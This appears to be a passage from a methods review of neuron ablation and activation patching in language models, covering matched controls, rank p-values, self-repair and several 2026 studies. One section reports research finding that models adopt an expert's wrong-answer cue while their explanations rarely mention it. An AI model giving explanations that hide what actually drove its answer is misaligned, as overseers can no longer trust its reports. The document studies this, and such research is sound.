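|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20 | −2.4 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.85 | |
| A | 20 | −2.3 | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.87 | Keep |
| B | 20 | −2.4 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 0.84 | Drop: twice the disturbance |
| C | 20 | −1.2 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.83 | Keep |
| D | 20 | +2.4 | 0.49 | 1.18 | 0.86 | Keep |
| E | 20 | −2.5 | 0.49 | 1.23 | 0.30 | Drop: rarely active |
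| F | 27 | −2.4 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.85 | Drop: different layer |
| G | 20 | −2.4 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 0.85 | Drop: output vector almost the same as the target's |

Matching on activation alone would have kept B and dropped C, when B should be dropped and C kept. Matching on raw polarity would have dropped D, even though D pushes toward the same answer by the same kind of change.

The researcher continues until there are 20 controls, then zeroes the target and each control in turn at the last token of the held-out prompts. Zeroing the target lowers the margin by 0.90 on average. For the controls, the average drop is 0.20 and the largest is 0.55. The excess effect is the target's effect minus the controls' average:

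0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70

So roughly a fifth of the original drop is what one would expect from zeroing any similar neuron. To judge whether the rest could be chance, the researcher can use the rank p-value, for which *FearCaut-Qwen* gives the formula

p = (1 + number of controls with an effect at least as large as the target's) / (1 + number of controls)

None of the 20 controls reaches 0.90, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If the target were just another member of the matched group, its effect would be equally likely to have any rank among the 21, so it would come first with probability 1/21.

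A study should report both the p-value and the excess effect because they measure different things. A target with an effect of 0.56 would also have ranked first and had a p-value of 1/21, but its excess effect would have been only 0.36. These numbers show that the neuron matters more at this position than similar neurons do, but not that the hypothesis correctly describes what the neuron does.

A large excess can also mislead when the controls have large effects. If zeroing the target lowered the margin by 3.0 and zeroing the controls lowered it by 2.0 on average, the excess would be 1.0, which is more than in the example. But a position where zeroing random neurons moves the margin by 2.0 is fragile, and the extra effect there may not reflect anything specific to the target. *Prune to Probe* (2026), which zeroes neurons to test whether a model's reasoning can stop, caps the effect of its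 matched random interventions and rejects any case where they exceed the cap, however large the gap between target and controls.

### Enough controls for several hypotheses

A p-value of 0.048 is just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but that threshold is meant for a single test. If the researcher tests five neurons, the chance of at least one false positive is much greater than 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five neurons needs a p-value of 0.01 or less.

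Twenty controls are too few to reach the 0.01 threshold for testing five hypotheses. With N controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so each of the five hypotheses needs at least 99 controls. With ten hypotheses, the threshold falls to 0.005 and each needs at least 199. At these minimum numbers, a hypothesis passes only if the target neuron's effect is larger than that of every control.

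Four-way matching may not leave that many. The 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sound like plenty. Suppose, though, that 10% have support close to the target's, half of those push the same way, and 5% of the remainder are within 10% of its change in length. That leaves about 36 neurons before the researcher has excluded any near-duplicates. (These percentages are also invented, and in a real layer the properties may be correlated, which could make the number larger or smaller.)

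Widening the tolerance on length from 10% to 30% might triple the group to about 108, enough for five hypotheses, but some controls would receive a change up to 30% larger or smaller than the target's. Researchers could also take neurons from adjacent layers, though this would make the layer match less exact. Testing fewer hypotheses is often the best solution, since two hypotheses need only 39 controls each.

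When the target is a set of neurons, even a small pool yields very many possible control sets. But sets drawn from a pool of 36 neurons will share many members, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred separate controls.

### What published studies have matched

No published study appears to match neurons on all four properties. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes close in audio models. It matches neurons on layer, how often the gate is positive and the gate's average value, but not on the sign of the full activation.

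Many studies match on layer alone. Yavuz compared each group of twelve neurons with one random group per question, drawn from the same layers, and lists this as a limitation. With a single control group, the rank p-value for any one question cannot be lower than 1/2.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) also used random neurons from the same layers. Suppressing nine supposed hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. Suppressing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. The paper concludes that random neurons did not reproduce the drop, but they reproduced 1.4 of the 2.4 points. The significance test compared the model with and without suppression, so it did not test whether the chosen neurons differed from the controls. In the other model, MedGemma 4B, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered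 accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8 points. These results are weak evidence that the chosen neurons are special.

*FearCaut-Qwen* is much more thorough. It identified 256 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B that seemed to help the model recognise fear in photographs, and compared them with four families of controls:

- Random neurons, equal in number, from the same range of layers. These test whether removing any 256 neurons would do.
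- Random neurons with the same number in each layer, which test whether depth explains the effect.
- Neurons matched one by one within the same layer on mean absolute activation. The tolerance is 10%, and if no neuron falls within it, the procedure takes the nearest one available.
- Neurons from a rerun of the whole selection process after shuffling the emotion labels. These test whether the process would find influential neurons even with no real pattern to find.

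Zeroing the 256 neurons made the model miss nine more of the 70 fear photographs in the test set. The study drew 20 control sets from each family, and none caused as many additional misses. Each comparison therefore gave p = 1/21, the minimum possible with 20 draws, and pooling all 80 draws gave p = 1/81, or about 0.012. The upper end of the 95% range was at most about 1.5 additional misses for the layer-matched and activation-matched families, and 3.5 for the shuffled-label family.

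The study also records each control set's layers and average activation, so readers can check how well it matched. But it matched controls only on layer and activation size, not on output vector length, sign or support. The researchers measured activations at the last prompt token, while the knockout applied to the whole prompt and the answer, so the disturbance at other positions could differ from what the match suggests. These limitations probably don't explain the gap between nine photographs and one or two, because the gap is so large.

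Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, tried to take the output vector into account. They studied networks trained to solve physics equations, and used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. For each target feature they chose the ten others with the lowest control score:

score = |difference in mean activation| + |difference in output vector length|

This uses the right two quantities but combines them incorrectly, because the disturbance depends on their product. For example, deleting a target with an activation of 4 and an output vector of length 0.5 makes a change of length 2. Deleting a candidate with activation 2 and length 1 makes a change of the same length, but that candidate has a score of 2.5. A candidate with activation 4 and length 1 makes a change twice as large, yet its score is only 0.5, so the procedure would select it over the first.

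This causes no problem in Patil and colleagues' experiments, because their training method fixes every output vector at length 1. The second term is therefore always zero, and the score reduces to a match on mean activation. But the mean mixes magnitude with support, so a feature that activates at 5 on a tenth of the points and a feature that activates at 1 on half of them both average 0.5.

The result of their comparison is also unclear. They measured how much of the physical domain contained 80% of a deletion's effect, and subtracted the controls' average from the target's value, so a negative difference means that the target's effect is more concentrated, as they expected. Their table has negative values for only two of the six equations, but they discuss positive values as successes. Either the table or the discussion must have the sign backwards, so the comparison can't count as evidence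 for or against the claim.

| Study | Layer | Polarity | Magnitude | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yavuz | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Yes | No | No | No |
| *FearCaut-Qwen* | Yes | No | Activation size only, within 10% | No |
| Cho and colleagues (features) | Yes | Always positive | Activation when active, within a factor of two | Not matched, but effects are averaged over active positions |
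| Patil and colleagues (features) | Only one layer studied | Always positive | Mean activation, which mixes magnitude and support | Not separately |

The features in the last two rows never have negative activations, so their raw signs always agree, but they may still push the output in different directions.

### Controls that do the same job

A control can be matched too closely. If it resembles the target so much that it has the same function, zeroing either neuron will have a similar effect, and the excess will be near zero even though both neurons matter. This overmatching turns a test of whether the target has a role into a test of whether it is unique.

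Support is the property most likely to cause this. Suppose the target is active on 85% of questions about capitals because it responds to capitals. Many other neurons in the layer with 85% support on those questions may be active for the same reason. One remedy is to measure support on unrelated prompts too, such as questions about cooking. If a neuron is active on 85% of capital questions but only 5% of cooking questions, it probably belongs to the group that the researcher is trying to study. A neuron that is active on 85% of both is a good control because it has the right support but no special connection with capitals.

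Excluding near-duplicates helps for the same reason, but the researcher can exclude too many neurons. If the controls leave out every neuron that responds to or promotes place names and every neuron with a high attribution score, only neurons with little connection to the task will remain, and almost any target will have a larger effect than they do. There is no exact rule for where to stop, so a sensible approach is to write the exclusions down in advance and repeat the analysis with a looser and a stricter version. If the excess effect disappears when the controls include neurons that respond to capitals, this suggests that the target shares its function with them, and a follow-up can zero the target and those neurons together.

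Sometimes it is useful to match controls on a property that seems close to the target's function, provided that the aim is clear. Cho and colleagues selected features whose output vectors pointed toward one word's embedding. Deleting any feature that pointed toward a word might have had a similar effect, so they also compared their features with controls matched on this alignment. Their chosen features still did more damage in eight of the nine cases tested. This control was demanding but fair, because the claim was about more than alignment.

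### One control for each rival explanation

Layer, polarity, magnitude and support are four of many possible alternative explanations for a neuron's effect. Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that each kind of evidence has its own alternative explanation and needs a control designed to reveal it. The control should resemble the target on everything else that could produce the effect, but carry no information about the variable in the claim. The evidence for the claim is the amount by which the target's effect exceeds the control's.

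The experiments concern whether a model, when explaining an answer, draws on what actually caused it. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, though their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then looked for signs that the computation behind the explanation used this cue. Three kinds of evidence each had a different control:

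| Evidence | Innocent explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Those components matter for any text | Random components of the same type from the same layers |
| Inserting activations from the answering stage changes the explanation | Any inserted activations would do so | Activations from a prompt with a different cue |
| A direction in the residual stream predicts which option the expert named | The information is present but unused, or the fitting method produces influential directions anyway | A direction fitted in the same way to shuffled labels |

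The last of these produced the most instructive result. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction predicted the cue almost perfectly, and erasing it shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities. The shift was tiny, about 0.28% of what changing the cue itself would do, but it was clearly greater than zero. It also beat a random direction drawn to resemble the model's typical activations, in all three repetitions. Many studies would have stopped there. But a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which had no information about the cue, reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The edits were of similar size, so magnitude didn't explain this. (Shuffling also changed which pairs of options the method compared, so the control was not perfect either.)

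In such cases, Eftekharizadeh requires the control to reproduce less than half of the target's effect, with 95% confidence. In the worked example above, the controls reproduced 22% of the effect (0.20/0.90), but whether they would pass depends on how much that figure varies between prompts.

These experiments edited directions rather than neurons, but the same lesson applies to neurons. Matched controls can show that a neuron is unusually influential for its layer, polarity, magnitude and support, but not whether the selection method would have found an equally influential neuron for a meaningless label. *FearCaut-Qwen*'s shuffled-label family tests this and had the widest range of the four families, which suggests that the selection method does favour slightly influential neurons. A study of a single neuron could do the same by shuffling which discovery prompts count as having X, rerunning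 the ranking many times, and testing the top neuron from each run.

Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring the edits an intervention made, because two directions of the same length can remove very different amounts from the stream. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the cue's component with its value under a different cue passed every test chosen in advance. An audit then found that the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the shuffled-label control's edit and twelve times as large as the random control's. Eftekharizadeh reports this imbalance along with the pass, and the difference in edit size could still explain the result.

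## Removing a neuron's contribution at one position

Once the hypotheses are fixed and the controls chosen, the simplest test is to remove the neuron's contribution at the stated token and measure how much the logit margin falls. Ablation does this by overwriting the activation with zero or an average value.

### The procedure

For one neuron, one position and one prompt, ablation works as follows:

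1. Run the prompt without any change and record the margin.
2. Attach a hook to the input of the down-projection in the neuron's layer. A hook is a small function that the software calls partway through a run, and it can read and replace the vector passing through.
3. At the chosen position, overwrite the neuron's coordinate with zero or its average. Leave every other coordinate and position alone.
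4. Let the remaining layers run and record the new margin. The effect is the first margin minus the second.
5. Remove the hook, then do the same for each control at the same position in the same prompt.

Averaging these effects over the held-out prompts gives the excess effect. Testing one hypothesis with 99 controls and 200 prompts takes 20,200 runs, so it helps to process prompts in batches.

Batching prompts makes it easy to intervene at the wrong token. Software pads shorter prompts to a common length, so the last prompt token can have a different index in each prompt. While the model writes an answer, most software processes only the newest token at each step, so a hook set to the last index will also intervene at every token the model writes.

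Many studies don't restrict the intervention to particular positions. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) zeroed neurons at every token except the first, which attracts a lot of attention regardless of its content. Zeroing neurons this broadly can show that they matter somewhere in the text, but not at which positions.

### Checking the hook

Before trusting any result, the researcher should run a hook that changes nothing and confirm that the logits match the unmodified model's exactly. *FearCaut-Qwen* ran this check before any analysis and got bit-identical logits. Its hook returns the vector it received, so the check shows only that attaching the hook doesn't change the logits. A stricter version overwrites the neuron with the value it already had at that position. This should also reproduce the clean logits, and the check will usually fail if the code reads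 one coordinate and writes to another.

Neither version detects a hook in the wrong place. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found this error in existing code for zeroing attention heads in GPT-2 small. Each head in a layer produces its own slice of a vector, and a projection matrix then mixes the slices. The code zeroed a slice after the mixing, when each coordinate could already contain contributions from all twelve heads. Huang compared this with the correct method, which zeroes the slice before the projection. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

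The same mistake is possible with neurons, because each coordinate of the MLP's output is a sum over all the neurons in the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, that output has 4,096 coordinates, so trying to zero "neuron 8079" there would cause an error. Trying to zero "neuron 500" would run without an error, but it would zero output coordinate 500 instead of removing the neuron's contribution.

Huang's code tests that the hook zeroes the requested entries and no others, and that removing the hook restores the original output. A position-restricted study can also test that activations at positions before the intervention stay the same in every layer.

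### Zero or an average

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to substitute for a neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation is always near −2.4 at the last token of a question, later layers have only ever received values near −2.4 there, and zero may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the neuron's supposed function. Zeroing gave misleading results in this way for Yavuz's capital-question neurons, whose activations barely varied between questions.

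Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of prompts, measured at the same position. The invented target neuron from the previous section has an activation of −2.4 on 85% of capital questions and close to zero on the rest, so its average over these questions is about −2.04. On a typical question, zeroing the neuron changes its activation by 2.4, but mean ablation changes it by only 0.36. Mean ablation therefore tests whether the model depends on how the neuron varies between capital questions. The controls need matching again for this smaller change. If the reference set were general text, the average might be close to zero, and mean ablation would be nearly the same as zeroing. For this reason, a study should report which prompts went into the average.

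*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on grammar tasks in seven models. In five of them, units' average activations were almost exactly zero, and the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where averages often differed clearly from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The experiment also shows why controls matter whichever value one uses. Mean ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 7.88% for the selected units and 5.82% for random units.

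Replacing a neuron's activation with its average can also give it an abnormal value, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. If the activation is +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half, its average is zero, a value it never takes. Optimal ablation instead uses the constant that least damages the model's predictions, which makes any remaining damage harder to attribute to a badly chosen constant.

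### Deleting features tied to one word

The single-word feature study by Cho and colleagues is one of the largest ablation comparisons with controls, though it ablates learned features rather than neurons. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever the feature was active. They took positions from 4,096 passages of web text and excluded features with fewer than five active positions.

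One study compared single-word features in Gemma-2-2B with magnitude-matched controls at the same positions, using 2,626 pairs from one family of autoencoders (GemmaScope) and 4,574 from another (BatchTopK). The paper describes five controls per feature, but its control counts imply five for BatchTopK and three for GemmaScope. Deleting the single-word features did more damage than deleting their controls, with effect sizes of 0.56 to 0.70 on a scale where 1 means the target always did more damage than its control. The difference persisted among the quarter of features with the weakest activations (0.27 to 0.43) and was greatest among the quarter with the strongest (0.69 to 0.83).

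These figures measure how consistently removing the targets did more damage than removing the controls, not the size of the effect. Removing a single-word feature lowered its word's logit by a median of only 0.0024 in GemmaScope and 0.0050 in BatchTopK, compared with 0.00006 for controls in both.

The control effects may also be tiny because some controls were inactive at the target's positions. The researchers matched each control on its average activation when active, which doesn't ensure that it was active at those positions. If many controls were inactive there, the comparison was partly between deleting an active feature and deleting an inactive one, which changes nothing. A neuron study can avoid this by measuring the controls' activations at the exact tokens where it will ablate them.

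In Gemma-2-2B, deletions in late layers did much more damage than deletions in early layers. With GemmaScope, the average logit drop was 0.262 in the last quarter of the layers and 0.020 in the first. Early deletions, however, caused more disturbance in the layers that followed. In Llama-3.1-8B, tested with a third family of autoencoders, damage did not rise with depth in this way. The largest average drop was 1.83, in layer 1, and by layer 30 the drop was 0.11. So a researcher can't correct for depth by assuming that later units always matter more.

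### The same neuron in a different case

Another kind of control removes the same neuron in a different context. If a neuron does one specific job, removing it should hurt the model's performance when that job is needed and have very little effect when it isn't.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, tested this in an 8-layer transformer trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell. In the final MLP, they found 91 neurons that are each active when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Every cell has one or two such neurons.

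The experiment used 1,000 boards on which two cells each had one possible digit left. When the model was about to fill one of these cells, the intervention replaced the activations of that cell's neurons with their averages. Because the neurons are in the final layer, only their activations at the latest token can affect that prediction. The logit for the cell's correct digit fell by 11.4 and its probability fell by 0.59, while the logit for the other cell's correct digit rose by 0.66. Both logit changes come from the same run, so a general disruption of the model can't explain the difference.

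Kniazev and Fijalkow also restricted an ablation to one token, though they ablated attention heads rather than neurons. They replaced the output of each of three heads with an average, but only at the marker that ends the list of clues. Logits for illegal placements rose by 0.94 to 1.69 in the part of the board that the head seemed to check, and fell slightly in a comparable part.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used a similar design on a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A pattern of pieces along a row, column or diagonal can make a move legal. For each of 60 squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column, and randomly picked one as the target. They then zeroed the neurons that seemed to detect the target pattern, both on boards where only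 that pattern made the move legal and on boards where only the other pattern did.

The move's logit fell by 1.61 on the target boards and 0.72 on the control boards. Without the squares near the centre, where the neurons seemed to have more overlapping roles, the drops were 1.85 and 0.68. For the remaining outer squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value on 7.7% of target boards and 0.8% of control boards. So the neurons help the model recognise their pattern, but it can usually do so in other ways.

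Singh and colleagues chose the boards by the state of the game, but they do not say whether they zeroed the neurons only at the token for the latest move. If they also zeroed them at earlier moves, that could have caused some of the damage.

This design matches the neuron's layer and output vector, but not necessarily its activation. If a neuron is inactive on the control boards, zeroing it there changes nothing, so the contrast partly repeats the activation record. The Sudoku test doesn't have this problem, because one change to the activations produced both measurements. Neither study tested matched control neurons, so they don't show whether other neurons with equally large activations would have had similar effects.

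### An effect on everything

Removing a neuron's contribution can have a larger effect than removing those of its matched controls, even when the neuron has no special connection to the task. Huang demonstrates this with attention heads, and the same applies to neurons.

GPT-2 small was given four random words followed by the first three again, and its task was to predict the fourth. Huang selected the five heads that mattered most on 100 examples and tested them on another 100. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the correct word's natural log-probability by 0.412 on average, which corresponds to losing about a third of its probability. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 control sets in either group produced as large a drop as the selected heads. The description of the experiment includes no restriction to particular positions.

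Huang then zeroed the same heads on addition problems and subtracted that effect from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so roughly two-thirds of the damage occurred on addition as well. For random sets of heads, the same difference ranged from −0.130 to 0.163 between the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the selected heads fell inside the control range (p = 0.078). When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, it was 0.492 and clearly outside the control range, so this lack of task specificity doesn't occur in every model.

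Accuracy would have been a poor measure here. GPT-2 small got none of the addition problems right, so ablation could not lower its accuracy. On copying it was 99.5% accurate, and its answers could stay the same even after a large loss of confidence. Log-probabilities and logit margins can change in both situations. Still, a task that the model can't do at all is a weak comparison, even with a continuous measure. For neurons that supposedly help to name capitals, questions that the model answers reliably, such as those about currencies, would be a better comparison.

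### Apparent self-repair

An ablation can also make an important neuron look unimportant, because later components often change in ways that partly restore the answer after a component is removed. This is usually called self-repair, a name that suggests the model detects the damage and activates a backup.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the margin and a later neuron always subtracts a third of what the first adds, so their net contribution is 2. Zeroing the first neuron removes both its 3 and the later neuron's −1, so the margin falls by only 2. The later neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation, even though its contribution rises from −1 to 0 and it appears to compensate for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

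One removal can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the first neuron by degrees. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and paired each statement with an opposite that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron's activation is a on a statement and a′ on its partner, setting it to a value v is a dose of

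λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of a and a′, and Δ = a′ − a. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

They then measured how much a later unit r contributed to the correct verdict at each dose. Between −1 and +1, the contribution followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ_r is the fixed strength of the response. A counterweight has a negative γ_r. A unit with a positive γ_r is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. Removing the core therefore also removes the relay's contribution, which makes the measured effect larger than the core's direct effect.

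Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers had selected units whose output vectors favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for neurons in general. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses well, whereas a backup that switched on at a threshold would have produced a bend.

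In the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, neuron 13033 in layer 27 contributed 5.7 logits against the correct verdict, summed over both statements in a pair. Setting the core neurons to their partner values reduced this opposition to 1.0 logits. The neuron contributed in favor of the correct verdict only at doses beyond the normal range.

The dose formula also shows why setting an activation to zero can be misleading. Suppose a core neuron's activation is −3 on a true statement and −1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which goes past the partner's value and pushes toward "false" more strongly than the false statement's own activation does. On the false statement, zero is a dose of +2, so the supposed removal strengthens the signal for the correct answer. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference set has equal numbers of true and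 false statements, but its dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 for individual pairs whose two activations were nearly equal.

This is good evidence against the idea that compensation always requires a component to switch on. But it comes from one task, with the verdict read at one token, and Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out true backups elsewhere. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to look for compensating components by removing the main ones and checking which others become more important. Its theoretical analysis shows that a dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component while the model is intact. Some of these apparently dormant backups could still be counterweights. For example, if own_r is 0.5 and γ_r is −0.5, the unit contributes nothing in the unmodified model and 0.5 when the core is at the midpoint.

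A small excess effect doesn't prove that a neuron is unimportant, because later neurons may compensate for its removal. A useful follow-up is to zero the target neuron together with the later neurons whose contributions rose when it was zeroed alone. If the margin falls by much more than the sum of the separate effects, those later neurons were making up for part of the loss.

### From dependence to mechanism

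A successful ablation shows that the answer depends on the neuron's activation at that token. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this causal relevance from a causal role, the operation the component performs. The same drop in the margin is often compatible with several roles.

The Sudoku neurons commit the model to filling a particular cell now, rather than working out its digit. Removing one lowers the correct digit's logit by 11.4, but that drop alone doesn't distinguish between these two roles. Kniazev and Fijalkow found that the neuron's output vector raises the logits of all nine digits for the cell by almost the same amount, and that in almost 99% of cases the correct digit already ranked first among the nine before the final MLP. Removing the neuron would therefore have greatly changed the margin between two cells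 but hardly changed the margin between two digits for the same cell.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation and using it to predict what should change, where and when, and what should stay the same. If a neuron helps to select "Austin" over "Texas", zeroing it at the last token should reduce the logit margin between them but leave other comparisons, such as "Austin" against "Boston", mostly unchanged. If it only signals that the answer should be a city, the logits for "Austin" and "Boston" should fall together.

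They also warn that suddenly removing a component can disturb the parts that depend on it. In their example from neuroscience, briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate loss therefore overstates how much the bird needs the region.

Even a well-supported role for one neuron is only part of a mechanism, which also includes how the parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with mice preparing a movement. When experimenters silenced a planning area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly recovered afterwards, but when they silenced the area in both halves, activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Silencing only one side could not have shown that each half can restore the other. Likewise, to claim that one neuron passes information about Texas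 to another that promotes "Austin", a researcher has to change the first neuron, check that the second neuron's activation changes as predicted, and show that holding the second at its original value blocks the effect on the answer.

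## Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from another prompt

Goodfire, an interpretability research company, gave Qwen3-32B a two-step riddle set in the Pride Lands of *The Lion King*. The model answered "Scar", the film's villain. When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons they had labeled "Lion King", the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. Yavuz reports these figures from Goodfire's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Nick Cammarata published in October 2026.

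The essay argues that most neurons in large models have one recognisable function, contrary to the common view that they mix unrelated concepts. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B found one main function for about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron). Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose.

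The riddle shows that the model needed the 18 neurons to answer correctly, but not what they contributed. They might carry information that points to Scar, or they might support the second step of any two-step question, so that without them the model falls back on the answer to the first step. The group's label doesn't settle this, because "Simba" is as much a Lion King answer as "Scar". Yavuz adds that the essay doesn't explain how Goodfire removed the neurons or why the group contained 18 of them.

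### What cancels in a replacement

A researcher can test what a neuron contributes without turning it off, by replacing its activation with its value from a different prompt. Resampling uses any other prompt of the same kind. In patching, the researcher chooses a prompt that differs from the test prompt in a known way, and can therefore predict which answer should become more likely.

Write a neuron's activation on prompt p as b + c(p), where b is its average over prompts of this kind and c(p) is its deviation from that average. Zeroing takes away both parts. Replacing the activation with its value on a source prompt s changes it by

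[b + c(s)] − [b + c(p)] = c(s) − c(p)

The constant part, b, is the same for every capital question, so replacing the activation with its value from another capital question changes only c. Any information about which capital to name must therefore be in c.

The procedure is the same as for ablation, except that the researcher first runs the source prompt and saves the neuron's activation at the corresponding position, such as the last prompt token. The hook then writes that value instead of zero or an average. Each control neuron receives its own activation from the source prompt.

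The new value is one the neuron produces on similar text, so replacement is less likely than zeroing to disrupt later layers with an abnormal input. The new value and the other activations can still form an unusual combination, because the rest of the network is processing the original prompt.

### Neurons that matter but hardly vary

Yavuz's first study, which found the nearly constant capital-question neurons described earlier, shows how convincing a group of neurons can look before anyone replaces their activations with values from another prompt. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". The margin was the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other letter. Yavuz chose 12 neurons from layers 14 and 21 and changed them only at the last prompt token, as in all the paper's experiments.

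Zeroing these neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The effects of zeroing each neuron alone added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing the whole group. Zeroing the same group also lowered the margin by 24% on ten questions that weren't used to choose it, and rephrasing a question barely changed which neurons mattered most. Many papers would have presented this group as a circuit for recalling capitals.

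But substituting activations from other capital questions changed the margin by 1% or less, whether or not the source question had the same correct letter. A typical activation had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed by only 0.12 from the neuron's average on the other questions.

The replacements therefore changed the activations by only about 5% as much as zeroing did. If the effect were proportional, the margin would fall by little more than 1%, which would be hard to detect here. The result shows that these neurons vary too little on these questions to have much influence on which option the model chooses. It doesn't rule out a larger influence if they varied more.

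The results for neuron 692 in layer 14 suggest what these neurons do instead. It had the largest effect on all ten questions, and still did when Yavuz swapped the two options, which changes the correct letter. A neuron with a constant activation adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, so its direct effect always favours the same letter. If neuron 692 supports the correct letter in both orders, it must act largely through later layers, perhaps by raising the probability of whichever option the model already ranks higher.

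### From Scar to Simba in smaller models

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions modelled on the Lion King riddle. One is "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, whom Yavuz calls the bridge, and then from Simba to Scar. The source prompt for patching covers only the first step: "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

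Yavuz tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. All three answered nearly every question about a separate fact correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions, and they typically gave the bridge when they were wrong. The neuron tests for each model used only questions where it answered both steps and the combined question correctly, with a margin of at least 1 over the bridge. That left 11 questions each for Qwen and Llama, and 10 for Gemma.

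For each question, Yavuz estimated every neuron's patching effect from its change in activation and its gradient, then measured the effects of the 300 neurons with the highest estimates. The final group had the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. Including the second six kept the group from containing only neurons that have large effects on their own.

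Patching the 12 neurons made the model prefer the bridge to the correct answer on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen, 10 of 11 in Llama and 8 of 10 in Gemma. The models' written answers began with the bridge in 9, 9 and 8 cases, respectively. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped the preference.

Yavuz also chose a separate group of 12 for each question by the effect of zeroing them. Some of Qwen's answers show how the two interventions differ:

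| Question (shortened) | No change | 12 neurons patched | Other 12 neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who killed the father of the Lion King's main character? | Scar | Simba | Simba |
| What language do people speak in the country whose capital is Madrid? | Spanish | Spain | Spanish |
| In which country was the painter of the Mona Lisa born? | Italy | Leonardo da Vinci | France |
| In which country is the city where the Beatles formed? | England | Liverpool, England | Liverpool, England |

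Patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7. Zeroing lowered the correct answer's logit by 5.4 and raised the bridge's by 2.7, or by only 0.5 in Qwen. Patching therefore did more than weaken the correct answer. That alone could have made the bridge win, because these models tend to answer with the bridge anyway. Patching and zeroing are harder to compare because they used different neurons.

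The counts of flipped answers probably overstate the groups' effect somewhat, because Yavuz chose each group by its effect on a particular wording of a question and then counted flips on that same wording. The random neurons weren't chosen this way. The rephrased questions are a fairer test. Yavuz ranked subsets of each group by their effect on the original wording and on the new wording, and the two rankings had correlations of 0.97 to 0.98.

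As in the first study, Yavuz matched the controls only on layer, not on polarity, magnitude or support. The selection formula multiplies by the change in activation between the two prompts, so the chosen neurons' activations probably changed much more than those of the random neurons. Since the random neurons flipped none of the 32 answers, layer alone can't explain the result, but a larger change in activation still could.

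### All 4,096 subsets

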